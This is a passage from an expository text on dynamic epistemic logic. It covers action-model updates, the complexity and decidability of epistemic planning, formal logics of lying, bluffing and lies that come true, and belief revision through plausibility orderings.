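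A modeller can catch such faults by checking the arrows in the action model before computing the product. If an agent's relation satisfies the condition for law T, 4 or 5 in both the epistemic model and the action model, it also satisfies that condition in the product. S5 agents therefore remain S5 after the public and semi-private messages. After the other two messages, Amina has no arrow to the actual world, so law T fails for her and her attitudes are beliefs rather than knowledge. Law D can also fail, as it can after a public announcement. For example, if Amina had already seen that the coin lay heads up, the misleading message would leave her with no arrows from (w1, g).

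### What an agent knows after an event

Reduction axiom 4 for announcements has a counterpart for events:

[A, e]K_a ψ ↔ (pre(e) → K_a [A, f]ψ for every event f to which a has an arrow from e)

The formula [A, e]ψ means that if e can happen, ψ holds after it. When e can happen, agent a knows ψ after it if a already knows that ψ would hold after each event a would consider possible when e happens. The Encyclopedia's example is a woman who watches a friend grow elated during a private phone call. She cannot tell which piece of news he is hearing, but everything she considers possible is good news, so she knows that he has had good news.

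In the story with the open door, Amina considers both e and f possible. She knows beforehand that Bao will know which side is up whether he hears "heads" or "tails", so the axiom implies that she knows afterwards that he knows. For her to know that the coin lies heads up, she would have to know beforehand that p holds after f. Since f can happen only if p is false, she could know this only if she already knew that p is true, which she does not.

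The other three axioms carry over with pre(e) in place of the announced formula. Every formula about events is therefore equivalent to one about the starting situation, and the short proof of completeness still works. Two successive events also merge into a single event, a pair whose precondition is that the first event, e, can happen and that the second can happen after it.

### What the calculation costs

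The product update can enlarge a model, whereas deleting worlds can only shrink it. If somebody repeats the private message to Bao n times, he learns nothing new after the first time, but the updates produce a model with 2^n + 1 worlds, or 1,025 after ten messages. Nearly all of these worlds are duplicates, which have the same facts and arrows to equivalent worlds, so they satisfy the same formulas. Merging the duplicates, a step called bisimulation contraction, brings the model back to three worlds.

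Aucher and Schwarzentruber (2013), in *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, proved that checking whether a formula with action models holds in a given model is PSPACE-complete. With public announcements alone, the check takes polynomial time. Their algorithm for action models keeps the original model and the list of action models, and follows one sequence of a world and its events at a time instead of building the enlarged model. It therefore needs little memory but possibly a lot of time.

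Aucher and Schwarzentruber show that the problem is this hard by translating statements of the form "for every value of x1 there is a value of x2 such that ...", where each variable is true or false, into instances of the problem. In the translation, x_i is true if the model contains a path of exactly i arrows that leads to a dead end. One event adds this path and another changes nothing, so choosing between them sets the value of x_i. The proof needs only one agent, and every precondition is ⊤. But it relies on dead ends, which S5 models do not have, and they left the S5 case open.

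Aucher and Schwarzentruber also proved that satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete, compared with PSPACE-complete for public announcements. NEXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time if it is allowed to guess. The hardness proof uses an operator for "whichever of these two events happens", without which the formulas would be exponentially longer. They report that in practice DEMO, a model checker built for this logic, was no slower than programs based on other methods, and often faster.

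### Planning who will know what

Epistemic planning is the search for a sequence of events that brings about a given pattern of knowledge, whereas model checking works out what the agents will know after a given sequence. *DEL-based Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Charrier and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a parent with a birthday present to collect from the post office. The goal is that the parent has the parcel, the husband knows this and so does not make the trip in vain, and the daughter does not know.

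A planning task consists of a starting model, a finite list of actions and a goal formula. Each action is an action model with a marked event. A solution is a sequence of actions from the list that can be carried out in order, after which the goal is true.

In one task, Anne has an even number and Bill an odd one, both from 0 to 6, and both players know that the numbers are consecutive. The six possible pairs, with Anne's number first, are (0,1), (2,1), (2,3), (4,3), (4,5) and (6,5). Suppose the actual pair is (2,1). The only available actions are truthful statements that one player knows, or does not know, the other's number. The goal is for both players to know each other's number.

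```
  0,1 --Bill-- 2,1 --Anne-- 2,3 --Bill-- 4,3 --Anne-- 4,5 --Bill-- 6,5
```

If Anne says that she does not know Bill's number, she rules out the pairs at the two ends. If Bill then says that he knows hers, only 2,1 and 4,5 remain, so Anne knows his number too. If the highest number were 2, there would be no solution, because the only pairs would be 0,1 and 2,1. Anne knows Bill's number in both, so no permitted statement would separate them.

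A search for a plan made only of announcements must end, because announcements only delete worlds. Other actions can add worlds, so a search that includes them may never end. Bolander and colleagues model the two generals problem with two actions, one for sending the messenger each way. Both actions have postconditions, which change basic facts, here the messenger's location. The model starts with two worlds and gains one with each delivery. Since no number of deliveries produces common knowledge, a program that looked for it by trying longer and longer plans would never stop.

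In 2011 Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen proved that no algorithm can decide, for every planning task, whether a solution exists. They used a model to encode the state of a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer. The actions carry out the machine's steps, and the goal is for the machine to halt. An algorithm for planning could therefore decide whether any given Turing machine halts, which is impossible. In *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning*, Aucher and Bolander proved that the problem remains undecidable even if the actions change only beliefs and not facts. It is already undecidable with two S5 agents, or with a single agent without law 5.

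Later work asked how simple the actions must be for an algorithm to exist.

| Preconditions may mention | Changes of fact may depend on | Is there an algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| only basic facts | no changes allowed | yes (PSPACE-complete) |
| only basic facts | only basic facts | yes |
| only basic facts | what agents know | no |
| what agents know, without nesting | no changes allowed | no |
| what agents know, without nesting | only basic facts | no |

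In the first row, the order of the actions doesn't matter, and repeating an action beyond a certain number of times cannot affect a goal with a given depth of nesting, so only finitely many combinations need checking. The two generals belong to the second row. Their models grow without limit, but one can construct a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, that accepts exactly the plans that work.

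*An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) settled the fourth row, which was the last open case. The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, which is known to be undecidable. In that problem, one is given a set of blocks, each with a string of digits on top and another below, and must find a sequence of blocks, with repeats allowed, in which the top and bottom rows spell the same string. The proof translates this into a planning problem. A plan first adds blocks, which are represented in the model as two growing branches of worlds. It then removes matching digits from the ends of the branches, and succeeds if no digits are left.

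Achilleos concludes that the nesting of knowledge in preconditions is the wrong measure of how hard planning is, because other restrictions do make it easier. One limits the length of the plan. Another requires that no two events in an action can happen in the same world, so the number of worlds never grows. The semi-private message to Bao meets this condition, since the coin cannot be both heads and tails, but the private message does not, because "nothing happens" is possible in every world. With a single agent who obeys law 5, planning is NP-complete.

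The complexity of planning also depends on the shape of the action models. Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber (2015), in *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning*, studied actions that have factual preconditions and change no facts. Planning with these actions is PSPACE-complete if the arrows between events form trees, and NP-complete if they form chains or each action has only one event.

*From Dynamic Epistemic Logic to Socially Intelligent Robots* (Bolander, 2023) describes a planning search that ignores differences between worlds beyond a chosen depth of nested knowledge, and uses this to shrink the model after each update. If the preconditions have at most c nested K's, the goal has o, and some solution has u steps, a depth of cu + o is enough to find a solution. For a four-step plan with c = 1 and o = 2, a depth of six is enough. The worst-case running time is a tower of exponentials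 that gets taller as the depth increases, so the method suits tasks with shallow nesting. *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025) instead guides the search with estimates from graph neural networks, which are learning systems that take graphs as input.

Bolander also defines a stricter kind of solution for agents who must act without a central planner. In an implicitly coordinated plan, the first agent knows that the first action is possible and that, once it is done, the second agent will know the same about the second action, and so on until the goal is reached. This excludes plans that would work but that the agents have no reason to carry out.

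### Deciding who suspects what

The product update is mechanical, but the modeller has to supply the action model, and an informal description of a scenario seldom specifies every arrow in that model. Pacuit (2012), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic II*, warns that an analyst's intuitions about an example often depend on unstated assumptions about what the agents know of the situation.

Suppose the door is shut but Amina suspects that somebody may have told Bao about the coin. The private action model then needs a third event, "Bao hears 'tails'", and links for Amina between all three events, because she cannot tell which has occurred. The product has four worlds. With only e, where Bao hears "heads", and f, where he hears nothing, it would have three, and the coin would lie heads up in every world where Bao knows which side is up. Amina would therefore know that Bao has not heard "tails", although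 nothing in the story could have told her so. Baltag and colleagues add a fourth world to their own model for the same reason when they use it to represent what Amina knows as well as what she believes.

Published models of the same story can differ in what the sender believes about a message's delivery. Aucher and Schwarzentruber describe the Battle of Waterloo, where Wellington sends Blücher a message proposing an attack at dawn. In their action model, when the message arrives, Wellington believes that nothing is happening, so afterwards he believes that Blücher does not know of the plan. Bolander and colleagues give the sending general a link between "the message arrives" and "the enemy captures the messenger", so he is unsure which happened. In both models, the sender does not know that the message has arrived, which is the formula Aucher and Schwarzentruber check. Only the second model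 fits a general who thought the message might get through. A modeller should therefore test what each agent believes about the event, as well as the formula of interest.

### Messages that wait to be read

The product update also assumes that agents always know how many events have taken place. Each update adds exactly one event to every world, so an agent never considers a world possible in which more or fewer events have occurred. In the private message, Amina wrongly believes that nothing happened, but the model still counts "nothing happens" as one event. This assumption fits e-mail poorly, because a message can wait for hours and nobody else knows when the recipient reads it.

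One repair is to let an agent be unable to distinguish between sequences of events of different lengths. Logicians have used this approach to model a puzzle about a hundred prisoners who can communicate only through a light switch in the interrogation room and do not know how many interrogations have taken place. *Axiomatisation for an asynchronous epistemic logic with sending and receiving messages* (Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois, 2025) instead treats sending and receiving a message as separate events. One operator in its logic stands for sending a true statement to everyone, and another for a particular agent receiving the next message in the queue.

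Suppose two friends, Alice and Bob, follow a podcast and listen to each episode when they like. Alice has heard the first episode. She considers three histories possible: Bob has not heard it, Bob heard it before she did, or Bob heard it after she did. If Bob has not heard it, he considers only one history possible, in which there has been no episode.

The logic assumes that agents receive messages in the order they were sent, that each message was true when sent, and that agents consider only histories made up of messages they have already received. The last assumption keeps the definition of knowledge from becoming circular, a problem that affected an earlier logic of this kind, but it also lets agents "know" things that are false. If the episode reveals p and Alice has heard it but Bob has not, Bob "knows" that Alice has not learned p. The operator K therefore behaves like belief, and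 the logic cannot represent Bob wondering whether he has missed an episode.

When no message has been sent yet, reduction axioms still translate every formula into one about the starting situation. Balbiani and colleagues give a complete system for the laws that hold after any history of messages, but it has no such translation, and some steps in its proofs need infinitely many premises.

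## Modelling lies and bluffs

In the action models so far, the messages that agents hear are true, even when another agent is wrong about who heard what. Suppose instead that Ann knows there is a dinner on Sunday and tells Bob that there isn't. Bob does not know whether there is a dinner, but he knows that Ann does. As before, p stands for "there is a dinner on Sunday".

```
  w1: p (actual)  ----Bob----  w2: not p
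```

A public announcement of ¬p would delete w1, the actual world. As van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues point out in *On the Logic of Lying*, the remaining model would have no actual world, so we could not evaluate what Ann and Bob believe there. The formula [¬p!]ψ is vacuously true at w1 for every ψ. Announcing K_a ¬p instead, to reflect that Ann is the speaker, fails in the same way because K_a ¬p is also false at w1.

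Deletion also fails to model lying because it turns S5 models into smaller S5 models, in which nobody has a false belief, while a successful lie must leave Bob with one. A logic of lying therefore needs to model belief instead of knowledge and use a different update.

### Cutting links instead of deleting worlds

Gerbrandy and Groeneveld's early alternative to Plaza's logic contains a suitable update, which logicians now call a believed announcement. A believed announcement of φ keeps all the worlds and basic facts, and removes only the agents' arrows to worlds where φ was false before the announcement.

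If somebody outside the model, rather than Ann, tells Bob that there is no dinner, Bob loses his arrows to w1, including the one from w1 to itself, and keeps his arrows to w2.

```
  w1: p  --Bob-->  w2: not p
```

The update is the same whichever world is actual, so Bob's new belief is true if the actual world is w2 and false if it is w1. When the announced statement is true, cutting arrows makes the same formulas true as deleting worlds would, because no remaining arrow leads to the worlds that deletion would remove.

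Van Ditmarsch and colleagues split the believed announcement into two operators. The formula [φ!]ψ still means that if φ is true, ψ holds after the announcement. The new formula [φ¡]ψ means that if φ is false, ψ holds after the announcement. The law for belief after a lie is:

[φ¡]B_a ψ ↔ (¬φ → B_a [φ!]ψ)

A deceived listener believes whatever a truthful announcement would have led them to believe, because all of the listener's remaining arrows lead to worlds where φ was true and the speaker was telling the truth. The other reduction axioms for lies are the same as those for truthful announcements, but with ¬φ as the condition instead of φ. Every formula about lies is therefore equivalent to one about the starting situation, and the usual completeness proof still works.

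Action models can express the same update with two events, a true announcement with precondition φ and a lie with precondition ¬φ. Every agent's arrows from both events lead to the true announcement, because the listeners believe the statement whether or not it is true.

As with deletion, an announcement of φ can leave an agent this trusting with no arrows, so that it believes everything. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the agent believed ¬φ beforehand. They see the result as vindicating Hannah Arendt, who wrote in 1967 that consistently substituting lies for truth destroys people's ability to tell the two apart. That reads a lot into a short derivation, since Arendt was writing about the cynicism of people who no longer believe anything, while these agents believe everything. The next section covers agents that reject announcements they find incredible,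 or revise their beliefs to accommodate them.

### Speakers who are also agents

The outsider in this first version sees the whole model and is never wrong or unsure, so any false statement the outsider makes is a lie. In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, van Ditmarsch compares the truthful outsider to a benevolent god and the lying one to the devil. Ann, by contrast, can be mistaken or have no opinion, and she should not come to believe her own lie.

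The last requirement means that we cannot model Ann's lie as an outsider's false announcement that she believes there is no dinner, even though modellers usually represent her truthful statement of φ as an outsider's announcement of B_a φ. The false announcement would cut every arrow to w1, including Ann's own arrow from w1 to itself. That is her only arrow from w1, so telling the lie would make her believe everything.

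Van Ditmarsch therefore treats the speaker and the listeners differently. When Ann says φ, she keeps all her arrows, while everyone else loses their arrows to worlds where she does not believe φ. Sincere and insincere announcements differ only in their preconditions and produce the same update.

| Ann says φ and is | Precondition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| truthful | B_a φ | She believes it |
| lying | B_a ¬φ | She believes the opposite |
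| bluffing | ¬B_a φ ∧ ¬B_a ¬φ | She believes neither |

If Ann's beliefs are consistent, exactly one of the three preconditions holds. "Truthful" here means honest, so if Ann wrongly believes φ and says so, she is truthful but mistaken. The outsider can lie but cannot bluff, because someone who sees the actual world knows whether each statement is true.

Writing [φ!_a]ψ for what holds after a truthful statement by Ann and [φ¡_a]ψ for what holds after a lie by her, the laws for lying are:

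- For the listener: [φ¡_a]B_b ψ ↔ (B_a ¬φ → B_b [φ!_a]ψ)
- For the speaker: [φ¡_a]B_a ψ ↔ (B_a ¬φ → B_a [φ¡_a]ψ)

Bob reasons as if Ann had told the truth, while Ann reasons about the effects of her lie. The laws for bluffing differ from those for lying only in the precondition and in Ann's awareness that she is bluffing.

The outsider is a special case of this logic. One can model the outsider as an agent whose only arrow from each world leads back to that world. This agent believes φ exactly when φ is true, so the two kinds of update coincide.

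The line between lying and bluffing is less clear for statements about the speaker's own beliefs. If Ann has no opinion about the dinner and says "There is a dinner", she is bluffing. If she says "I believe there is a dinner", she is lying, because by law 5 she believes she has no such belief. Yet the two remarks have the same effect on Bob. Van Ditmarsch prefers to call both bluffs. He shows that one can always rewrite a statement in a standard form, without the speaker's references to her own beliefs, before classifying it.

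A lie can succeed without making the listener believe its exact words. Suppose it is dry in Seville, and Ann tells Bob that it is raining there and that he doesn't know it. Her statement is a Moore sentence, which Bob cannot consistently believe as a whole. The lie still succeeds if he comes to believe that it is raining.

### What Ann and Bob believe after the lie

With these definitions, the lie about the dinner takes one step to compute. Ann says ¬p at w1, where she believes p, so the precondition for lying holds. Bob loses his arrows to w1, the only world where Ann does not believe ¬p. Ann keeps her arrows from w1 to w1 and from w2 to w2.

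| At w1 | In words | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | There is a dinner | true | true |
| B_a p | Ann believes there is | true | true |
| B_b ¬p | Bob believes there is not | false | true |
| B_b B_a ¬p | Bob believes that Ann believes there is not | false | true |
| B_a B_b ¬p | Ann believes that Bob believes there is not | false | true |
| B_a B_b B_a ¬p | Ann believes that Bob thinks she was honest | false | true |

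Bob is wrong about the dinner and about what Ann believes, while Ann's beliefs are all true, including those about Bob's two mistakes. Bob considers only w2 possible. At w2, both of them believe that there is no dinner, both believe that they both believe it, and so on, so Bob wrongly believes that this is a common belief. Their beliefs are still consistent, so the model satisfies the laws of KD45, but law T now fails for Bob.

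This example resembles testimony about an alibi, since the court assumes that the witness knows whether the accused was at home. For situations where the listener may doubt that the speaker knows anything, Van Ditmarsch and colleagues draw a second starting model, with two more worlds in which Ann has no opinion. If Ann says "There is no dinner" in that model, Bob keeps only his arrows to the one world where she believes it.

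| Actual world | Ann's remark is | What Bob then gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner, and Ann knows | a lie | nothing |
| No dinner, and Ann knows | truthful | the dinner and Ann's belief |
| Dinner, and Ann has no opinion | a bluff | nothing |
| No dinner, and Ann has no opinion | a bluff | the dinner, but not Ann's belief |

Bob has the same beliefs about the dinner and about Ann's opinion of it in all four cases. In the last case, he gains a true belief from a speaker who was only guessing.

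If Bob had independent reasons to disbelieve Ann, he might also wonder whether she was lying or mistaken. He cannot be sure if he has only beliefs, since he may be wrong about the dinner and about what Ann thinks of it. In many games, however, the rules make it common knowledge what each player could have known at the start, so a listener can sometimes know that the speaker does not believe what she says.

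### Lies that come true

An announcement can make a true statement false, as with the Moore sentence. If agents can believe false announcements, an announcement can also make a false statement true. *True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2018) uses believed announcements to study statements of this second kind. It adopts the outsider's version, where a lie is just a false announcement, and sorts statements into four types.

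| Before | After | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | successful | p |
| true | false | self-refuting | p ∧ ¬B_b p |
| false | true | true lie | p ∨ B_b p |
| false | false | impossible lie | p |

A statement belongs to a type if the change holds in every model where the statement starts with the value in the first column. The basic fact p appears twice because announcements never change basic facts, whether true or false.

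For the true lie, suppose there is no dinner and Bob has no opinion. Somebody tells him, "Either there is a dinner, or you believe there is." Both halves are false. Bob knows his own beliefs, so he can tell that the second half is false and concludes that the first must be true. He now believes that there is a dinner. There still isn't one, but the second half of the statement has become true, which makes the whole statement true.

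The shorter statement "You believe there is a dinner" also becomes true, but only because Bob ends up believing everything. He knows that the statement is false, so accepting it leaves him with no arrows. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore concentrate on true lies that the listener considers possible beforehand. For a single listener, they characterise these completely by their form. They also prove that without conditions on the arrows, the only true lies are statements that can never be false. The example depends on Bob's awareness of his own beliefs.

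Repeating an announcement can change its truth value more than once. For any sequence of "true" and "false", even an infinite one, Ågotnes and colleagues construct a model and a statement whose truth value follows that sequence as the speaker repeats it. The listeners' beliefs stay consistent throughout.

A lie can also come true because of what the listener says next. Van Ditmarsch's example is the riddle from the last section, in which Anne and Bill have consecutive numbers, but without the upper limit of 6. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne truthfully says that she does not know Bill's number, which rules out that she has 0. Bill then says that he knows hers. This is a lie, because he cannot tell whether she has 2 or 4. If he had 1, it would be true, since he could have inferred from Anne's remark that she has 2. Anne believes him, wrongly concludes that he has 1, and announces that she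 knows his number. If she had 4, she would know that Bill has 3 or 5 and is therefore lying. Bill can thus infer from her announcement that she has 2, so what he said is now true.

Other lies come true because they lead people to change the facts. In a story that Ågotnes and colleagues adapt from a Chinese folktale, Mei wants her friends Yingtai and Shanbo to come to a party. Each will come if and only if they believe that the other will. Neither knows how the other feels, so neither plans to come. Mei privately tells Yingtai that Shanbo is coming, and then privately tells Shanbo that Yingtai is coming. Both statements are false when she makes them, provided Yingtai has not yet decided to go when Mei speaks to Shanbo. Each friend believes her and decides to go, which makes both statements true.

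This takes four events: two private lies and two private changes of plan. The starting model has four worlds, one for each combination of the friends' plans. After the lies, Yingtai believes that Shanbo is going and that he does not know whether she is. Shanbo believes the same about her. Each change of plan has a postcondition. For example, "Yingtai is going" becomes true if she believes that Shanbo is going. In the final model, both are going, and each expects the other to be surprised.

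Some predictions that seem to fulfil themselves come true for other reasons. According to a Chinese legend, the general Pang Juan found the words "Pang Juan dies under this tree" carved on a trunk, lit a torch to read them, and died in the ambush that the light set off. Ågotnes and colleagues point out that he would also have died if the carving had been about the moon, or if there had been no carving and he had lit the torch to look at a gnarled trunk. His change in belief therefore played no part in making the sentence true.

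### Working out what kind of speaker one is hearing

With believed announcements, the listener never considers that the speaker may be lying. In Raymond Smullyan's knights and knaves puzzles, by contrast, a visitor to an island knows that every inhabitant is either a knight, who says only true things, or a knave, who says only false things, and has to work out who is which. *Reasoning about Agent Types* describes solving such puzzles as identifying the speaker's type, and presents a formal framework for doing so. Van Ditmarsch credits Liu and Wang with a logic whose formulas can refer directly to truthful, lying and bluffing agents.

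In a small puzzle that illustrates the method, there are two islanders, a and b, and a says, "We are both knaves." Each world must now specify the type of each speaker.

| a | b | "We are both knaves" | Could a say it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| knight | knight | false | no |
| knight | knave | false | no |
| knave | knight | false | yes |
| knave | knave | true | no |

Only the third world remains, so a is a knave and b is a knight. The visitor learns from the remark that a is a knight if and only if the statement is true. This is true, so the visitor can process it by deleting worlds, as with any truthful public announcement. Nobody ends up with a false belief, even though the speaker has lied. If a had said "I am a knave", no world would remain, because no islander can say that.

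If the visitor knows nothing about a speaker who says p, two kinds of world remain possible: those where the speaker is a knight and p is true, and those where the speaker is a knave and p is false. The visitor cannot tell from the remark alone whether p is true, but later learning either the speaker's type or whether p is true will reveal the other.

The philosopher George Boolos published a harder puzzle of this kind, known as the Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever. Of three gods, one always tells the truth, one always lies, and one answers at random. The solver may ask three yes-or-no questions, each to a single god, and must work out which god is which. The gods understand the questions but answer "da" or "ja", and the solver does not know which means yes. There are six ways to assign the three types and two possible meanings of the words, so a model needs at least twelve worlds. Three answers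 can form only eight patterns, so no strategy can guarantee finding both the gods' types and the meanings of the words. However, eight patterns can be enough to distinguish the six assignments, and the solver only has to identify the gods.

This method works because the visitor knows in advance which types exist and what each would say. Outside puzzles, few people lie every time. The modeller must also decide whether a liar's statements have to be false or only believed false by the liar. If they are always false, a listener who knows the speaker is a knave is never misled. If the liar only has to believe they are false, some may be true by mistake, so the model would also have to represent what the liar believes.

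### When a lie comes to light

In the riddle about consecutive numbers, some lies fail immediately. Suppose Anne, who again has 2, opens by saying that she knows Bill's number. Only a player with 0 could truthfully say this. Bill has 3, so he knows that Anne has 2 or 4 and is therefore lying. Anne could not have foreseen this, because for all she knew Bill had 1, in which case he would have believed her and concluded that she had 0.

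After this lie, Bill has no arrows left and believes contradictions. Van Ditmarsch uses this to model Bill's reply, "That's a lie", as a truthful statement that his beliefs have become inconsistent. If he had 1, they would still be consistent, so Anne learns from his protest that he has 3. The protest can also be a lie. If the numbers were 0 and 1, Anne's opening statement would be true, and she would know that Bill had no grounds for protesting.

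A lie is harder to correct once the listener has believed it. After hearing that there is no dinner, Bob has arrows only to w2. If Ann then admits that the dinner is on, and Bob believes this announcement too, it cuts those arrows as well, leaving him with none, so he believes every statement. Cutting arrows cannot reopen a possibility the listener has ruled out, so recovery from a lie needs a way to restore arrows.

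Li and van Eijck (2022), in *Public Announcements, Public Lies and Recoveries*, distinguish two kinds of public lie. A simple lying update only announces the falsehood, and leaves the listeners' convictions about what is true intact. A two-step lie can overturn even a conviction, because it first suggests that the falsehood may be true, which gets the listeners to consider a possibility they had excluded. Announcing the falsehood can then remove the alternatives.

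Li and van Eijck find that liars can also use the tactics for correcting false beliefs, turning a falsehood into a conviction shared by the whole audience. They also consider agents who believe whatever they think is more than 50% likely. Liars may have an advantage with these agents, because people who want to inform the audience may start from different probabilities than it does and can announce only truths, while a liar can say whatever changes the audience's beliefs most. The stated aim of an earlier talk, *Public Lies and How to Recover From Them* (van Eijck, 2017), was to give a formal picture of brainwashing by repeated public lies.

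### The missing intention to deceive

These logics take their definition of lying from Augustine's *De Mendacio* ("On Lying"), written in about AD 395. A liar, in the translation that van Ditmarsch and colleagues quote, is someone "who has one thing in his mind and utters another in words". By this definition, a person who says something false but believes it is not lying, while a person who says something true but thinks it false is. Van Ditmarsch's logic for speakers in the model classifies both cases as Augustine does. The outsider's version cannot, because it depends only on whether the statement is true, and so it would count every honest mistake by an ordinary speaker as a lie.

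Augustine also says that the liar's fault is the desire to deceive, which neither version represents. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues accept that the intention to mislead is part of lying, but they leave it out so that they can study the change in information separately. They compare this to theories of belief revision, which describe how somebody takes in new information after deciding to accept it, but not how they came to accept it. When the speaker is outside the model, there is also no agent in it who could have the intention. They suggest one could add intentions by giving each agent a second relation, for preferences, which is independent of the agent's beliefs.

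Without a condition on the speaker's intentions, the precondition B_a ¬φ also covers statements that are not lies. In the fairy tale after which van Ditmarsch named his paper, a crab chases a hare and a cow is on a roof. The narrator believes none of it, so each sentence meets the precondition, but the narrator does not expect anyone else to believe it either. Tactful remarks can also meet the precondition. In another of van Ditmarsch's examples, you know that the person you are talking to knows a colleague is getting divorced, but you begin, "You may not know that she is getting divorced." You believe this is false, but hardly anyone would call you a liar.

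The game Liar's Dice raises the same question. In a simplified version, one player looks at a tossed coin and may say "heads" after seeing tails. The other player knows that the rules allow this and treats both outcomes as equally possible, so the remark deceives nobody. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues, who analyse this version, conclude that it is not really lying when players are supposed to lie. The precondition for lying still holds, so the difference between this game and Ann's remark about the dinner is what the listener expects.

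Van Ditmarsch proposes a stronger precondition for successful lies. It also requires that the listener considers φ possible, and that it is common knowledge between the two that the speaker has an opinion about φ and the listener has none. This excludes the fairy tale and the remark about the divorce, but it still includes a joke that the listener takes seriously. If Ann says "There is no dinner" with heavy irony and Bob believes her, every condition holds, even though she did not want him to believe it.

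Van Ditmarsch also acknowledges that nothing in the logic represents Ann as the one who acts. Suppose a faulty thermometer shows that it is freezing outside. Ann knows that it is faulty and that the day is mild, while Bob trusts the reading and assumes that Ann does too. The resulting model is the same as if Ann had told Bob that it was freezing. The logic therefore covers any case in which one person comes to hold a false belief and wrongly thinks that another shares it. The models represent what each person believes about the other, as well as the false belief itself. But whether the event is a lie also depends on Ann's aims, which these models leave out.

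## Modelling listeners who may disbelieve what they hear

Suppose Bob believes that there is a dinner on Sunday, but he is wrong, and somebody truthfully announces that there is none. As before, p stands for "there is a dinner on Sunday". The announcement deletes every world that Bob's belief arrows lead to, so he ends up believing everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses this failure in a formula that is valid for every φ:

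B_b p → [¬p!]B_b φ

Cutting arrows, as in the logics of lying, leads to the same collapse, in which a listener who finds out that he was wrong comes to believe everything. People often find out that they were wrong without this happening. The model can't represent this because belief arrows show what Bob believes now, but not what he would believe instead if he had to give up one of his beliefs.

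### Listeners who reject contradictions

The simplest repair is to let listeners ignore any statement that contradicts their beliefs. Van Ditmarsch calls such listeners sceptical and builds on an earlier proposal by Steiner. For a single listener, the action model has three events. In two of them, one where the announcement φ is true and one where it is false, the listener considers φ possible and accepts it. In the third, he already believes ¬φ and does not change his beliefs. His beliefs therefore remain consistent whatever he hears.

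With two listeners, the model needs seven events, because one may accept the statement while the other rejects it. A listener who rejects it can still learn something about the other listener. If Bob is sure there is no dinner but thinks Carol may have no opinion, then after they both hear "There is a dinner", he thinks she may now believe it.

Scepticism also changes the riddle about consecutive numbers, in which Anne has 2, Bill has 3, and Anne falsely says that she knows his number. If Bill is sceptical, his beliefs stay consistent and he still thinks that she has 2 or 4. Van Ditmarsch adds informally that Bill now has a reason to favour 2, because Anne could then have hoped he would believe her, while if she had 4 she would have known that he could not.

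This repair makes it impossible to correct a sceptical listener's false beliefs. If Bob wrongly believes that the dinner is on, perhaps because he accepted a lie, he will ignore every truthful announcement that it is off. Van Ditmarsch considers this response too weak, and believing everything too strong.

### Ranking the possible worlds

A listener who accepts correction has to decide which old beliefs to give up. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson founded the modern theory of belief revision in 1985 with a set of rules for making this choice, known as AGM after their initials. Roughly, the listener should believe the new statement, stay consistent, and keep as many old beliefs as possible. The AGM rules cover a single agent's beliefs about facts. Dynamic epistemic logic extends the idea to several agents and to beliefs about beliefs.

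It does so with plausibility models. The worlds fall into cells for each agent, as in S5, and the agent also ranks the worlds within each cell by how plausible they are. Ties are possible, but the agent must be able to compare any two worlds in a cell, and every non-empty set of them must have a most plausible member. Three attitudes then have simple definitions:

- K_b φ is true if φ is true at every world in Bob's cell.
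- B_b φ is true if φ is true at the most plausible worlds in his cell.
- B_b(φ | ψ) is true if φ is true at the most plausible of the worlds in his cell where ψ is true.

The last of these, conditional belief, supplies the missing fallback. If Bob wrongly believes p, his cell still contains the actual world, where p is false, but ranks it as less plausible. A truthful announcement of ¬p deletes the worlds he found most plausible, and the most plausible of the remaining worlds then determine his beliefs. His beliefs no longer collapse, because a true announcement never deletes the actual world.

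The reduction axiom for belief after an announcement changes accordingly:

[φ!]B_b ψ ↔ (φ → B_b([φ!]ψ | φ))

The formal language has to include conditional belief, because two people with the same current beliefs can differ in what they would believe if one of those beliefs proved false, and so react differently to the same news.

A true announcement can cause a listener to replace a true belief with a false one. Suppose there is a dinner at the Greek restaurant, but Bob thinks a dinner at the Italian restaurant is most plausible, no dinner is less plausible, and a dinner at the Greek restaurant is least plausible. He correctly believes that there is a dinner. If somebody truthfully tells him that there is no dinner at the Italian restaurant, he wrongly concludes that there is no dinner at all. Van Benthem and Smets (2015) describe a model like this in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*, under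 the heading "Misleading with the truth". Logicians call a belief safe if it holds at the actual world and at every world the agent considers at least as plausible. A safe belief about facts withstands every true announcement.

### Three ways to accept a statement

Deleting worlds suits a source that the listener takes to be infallible. For sources that might be wrong, the listener can keep all the worlds and change only their order. The two standard ways of doing this are:

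- **Radical upgrade.** All the worlds in the cell where φ is true move ahead of all those where it is false. Within each group, the old order remains.
- **Conservative upgrade.** Only the most plausible of the worlds where φ is true move to the front. The rest keep their old order.

Let p stand for "there is a dinner" and q for "it is raining". Bob is indoors and believes both. His ranking of the possible worlds, from most to least plausible, is pq, p¬q, ¬pq, ¬p¬q. Somebody tells him that there is no dinner. He then looks out of the window and sees that it is dry, which deletes every world where q is true.

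| Response to "not p" | New order | Order after seeing that q is false | Final belief about the dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | ¬pq, ¬p¬q | ¬p¬q | there is none |
| Radical upgrade | ¬pq, ¬p¬q, pq, p¬q | ¬p¬q, p¬q | there is none |
| Conservative upgrade | ¬pq, pq, p¬q, ¬p¬q | p¬q, ¬p¬q | there is one |

Before Bob looks outside, all three responses give him the same plain beliefs, that there is no dinner and that it is raining. But conservative upgrade has moved only one world, ¬pq, which is eliminated when Bob sees that it isn't raining. The remaining worlds keep their old order, so he goes back to believing in the dinner. This reversal is hard to defend as a response to testimony, since the weather has nothing to do with whether the speaker was right. Conservative upgrade is attractive because it changes the old ranking as little as possible while still making Bob believe what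 he hears.

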